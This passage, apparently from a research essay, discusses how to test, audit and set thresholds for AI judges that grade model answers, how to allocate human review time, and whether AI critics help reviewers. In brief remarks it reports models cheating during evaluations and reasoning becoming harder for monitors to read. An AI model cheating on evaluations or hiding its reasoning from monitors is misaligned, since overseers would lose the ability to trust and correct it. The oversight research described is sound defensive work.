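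Even training on correct labels raised accuracy on new MMMU questions by only 0.8 points, so the verifier wasn't the only cause. Lin separates the causes with two angles. The first is between the directions in which the verifier's labels and correct labels would push the learner's parameters. The second is between the effect of correct labels on the training questions and their effect on new ones. If the angles add up to less than 90°, a small training step in the verifier's direction must also point the right way for new questions. They added up to 79° in the MathVista case and about 140° in one MMMU case. A sum above 90° doesn't prove that training will fail, but in the MMMU case the verifier's labels did push slightly the wrong way.

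Training against a flawed reward may also make the remaining errors harder to find. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies flawed rewards as one reason a policy's written reasoning becomes less useful to a monitor. An uneven judge gives this kind of reward, although its effect on the reasoning could be smaller.

### Testing and auditing the judge

Before deployment, a developer should measure the share of natural errors of each type that the judge catches and the share of flawless answers it rejects. With 100 errors of each type, the standard error is 3 percentage points at a catch rate of 90% and 5 points at 55%. That sample is large enough to show that the judge is uneven, but too small to distinguish 55% from 60%.

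The errors used to test a judge should come from the policy it will oversee. In Lin's MMMU experiments, the answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred were right 78% of the time for one learner and 41% for another, partly because the second learner more often failed to write any correct answer.

Each error type also needs its own threshold, because the same score can correspond to different error rates. Suppose 97% of the answers with a perception score above 0.8 contain no perception error, but only 80% of those with a reasoning score above 0.8 contain no reasoning error. A developer who can accept an error rate of 5% for each type can keep 0.8 for perception but needs a higher threshold for reasoning. If no threshold is high enough, the judge shouldn't pass such answers on its own. Applying both thresholds can also reject more flawless answers. If each rejects a different 5% of them, the judge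 rejects 10% in total.

Setting a different threshold for each error type requires a judge that scores each type separately. If the judge gives only one score, the developer can still set thresholds by task, for instance one for reading charts and another for multi-step calculations.

Lin's results suggest basing the threshold on the judge's confidence in the answer it accepts rather than on that answer's lead over the alternative. In one MMMU analysis, 52% of the preferred answers were right. Keeping the 40% of pairs with the most confidently preferred answers raised this to 87%, while keeping the same number with the widest score gaps lowered it to 47%. A wide gap can mean that both answers are bad but one is much worse. Training only on confidently preferred answers turned the average loss of 1.4 points on new MMMU questions into a gain of 1.0.

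Once the judge is in use, the developer can plant known natural errors among ordinary outputs and count how many the judge catches. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a similar check for a monitor that looks for models cheating during evaluations. Staff identified real cases by hand, used them to estimate how many the monitor misses, and treated the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

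The planted errors also give an estimate of the total. If the judge catches 55% of them and has correctly flagged 60 other errors, there were probably about 60 / 0.55 ≈ 109 such errors, of which it missed 49. This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to catch as the others, but they may well be easier, because someone has already found them. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in code, where natural bugs that human raters had flagged were typically easier for people to spot than bugs inserted on purpose. Mistakes found only because something later went wrong are better for audits.

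The test set has to change as the policy improves, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch. Keeping some old errors in the set makes it easier to see why the judge's accuracy has changed. If the judge still catches the old errors but misses more of the new ones, the drop in accuracy comes from the policy's new mistakes rather than from a change in the judge.

### Dividing a fixed review budget

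The obvious plan is to send human reviewers where the judge is weakest, but review time matters too. Suppose the judge has passed 2,000 chart-reading answers that contain 10 perception errors and 2,000 multi-step answers that contain 45 reasoning errors, the same ratio as in the filtered batch. A reviewer needs 3 minutes for a chart-reading answer and catches 90% of the errors, but needs 12 minutes for a multi-step answer and catches 70%. The number of errors caught per hour is

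(60 / minutes per answer) × share of answers with an error × share of errors the reviewer catches.

The table shows what 100 hours of review would achieve.

| Answers reviewed | Number reviewed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Chart-reading answers only | 2,000 | 9.0 |
| Multi-step answers, chosen at random | 500 | 7.9 |
| Half the hours on each, chosen at random | 1,250 | 8.4 |
| Multi-step answers with the lowest judge scores | 500 | 15.8 |

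Checking multi-step answers chosen at random catches slightly fewer errors than checking the charts, even though the judge is much weaker on reasoning. The plan works only if the judge's scores help select which answers to check. The last row's figure depends on the assumption that the lowest-scoring quarter contains half the errors.

That assumption is realistic for current models. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a model states more confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one, and found 73% for Claude Sonnet and 68% for Gemini. At 70%, the least confident quarter of answers would contain about half of the errors if the confidence scores follow bell curves.

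With another 100 hours, the reviewers should move to the charts. The remaining 1,500 multi-step answers contain 22.5 errors, and reviewing 500 of them would catch only about 5. But if a missed reasoning error did three times as much harm as a misread chart, the reviewers should finish the multi-step answers first.

Some hours should still go to checking randomly chosen answers, because a mistake that the judge passes with high confidence never reaches the low-scoring group. Ten hours would cover 50 multi-step answers and catch about one error, which is too few to estimate the error rate well. A small random sample can still reveal a kind of mistake that nobody was looking for, but planted errors are better for measuring the catch rate.

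### Whether people judge better with an AI critic

Reviewers could also use an AI critic that points out possible mistakes. An early example is CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained to write critiques of code. It caught more inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. Reviewers who started from the critic's draft wrote more complete critiques than reviewers without it, but their critiques were no more complete than the critic's own. They mainly helped by removing false alarms, so they reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone.

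McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that a human rater had called flawless. Where the critic reported a problem, a person who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. These results show that a critic can direct reviewers to mistakes that others missed. They don't measure how much a critique improves human judgement, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged.

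Results since then depend on the task. For fact-checking, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that choosing between human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than using either alone. AI help also made people more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it included the AI's verdict and explanation. Showing only search results and evidence worked better.

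The benefit nearly disappeared on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with people recruited online. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions, and the people's majority answer was right on 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between them, which used a separate threshold for each group of tasks, reached 69.3%. A perfect rule could have gained only about 9 points over the model alone, because people were seldom right where the model was wrong.

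People and models were more evenly matched in the study by Shi and colleagues, which covers 3,957 items on topics such as deception, unsafe agent actions and reasoning. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Choosing whichever was right on each item would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. On average, the selection rules tested in the study captured none of that gain, even when Shi and colleagues picked the best rule for each setting with hindsight.

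People were worse at correcting the AI when they had its help. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time on their own but 20.6% after seeing three candidate answers from the model. Breaking the question into parts with Gemini's help had nearly the same effect. People also recognised 81% to 85% of unsafe agent plans with help, compared with 90% without it. These comparisons between conditions don't come from a randomised experiment, but the drop in accuracy on questions the model got wrong is large and appeared with both kinds of help.

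This matters more for catching a judge's mistakes than for overall accuracy. If the same percentages applied to the 22.5 reasoning errors left in the filtered batch, unaided reviewers would find about 8 and assisted reviewers about 5.

None of these studies shows that people with an AI critic catch more reasoning errors than the critic does alone. Explanations may not help much either. Zhu and colleagues had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But most participants in these newer studies were not specialists, and experts might gain more from a critic.

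A sensible precaution is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the judge's. *DOCUEVAL* (2025), a tool for evaluating documents, enforces this and then shows both assessments side by side. This keeps the reviewer's first verdict independent of the judge, and the reviewer can still use the judge's critique to catch something they missed. The review budget has to cover the extra time this takes per answer.

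### Whether better models will make this unnecessary

An opposing view is that stronger general models and formal checks will close the gap without special thresholds, audits or reviewers. Results from general reasoning models and formal proof checkers support this view in mathematics and code.

Training also depends less on human labels than it used to. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a model writes feedback on solutions while it can see the reference solution, then learns to give similar feedback without the reference. This teaches the model to catch flaws in plausible but wrong solutions, and using the trained model improved results in mathematics and science.

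Agents' work is harder to cover this way, because someone first has to specify what counts as success. *Veritas* (2026) automatically generates a verifier for each agent task, and its verdicts agreed with the official ones better than those of seven simpler systems on all four benchmarks. When the generated verifiers erred on command-line tasks, they mostly rejected correct work, while the official checks more often accepted wrong work. Rejecting correct work is usually the safer mistake in a filter, though not necessarily in training.

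Progress in general models improves policies as well as judges, so a judge's higher score on a fixed benchmark doesn't show that it has closed the gap with the policy it oversees. Recent models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). This limits any judge that reads their written reasoning.

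A developer can test the judge instead of predicting who is right. A few hundred recent natural errors, sorted by type, are enough to show whether a large gap remains. If the judge catches reasoning errors as often as perception errors for several generations of the policy, the developer can drop the extra reviewers and keep running the test.
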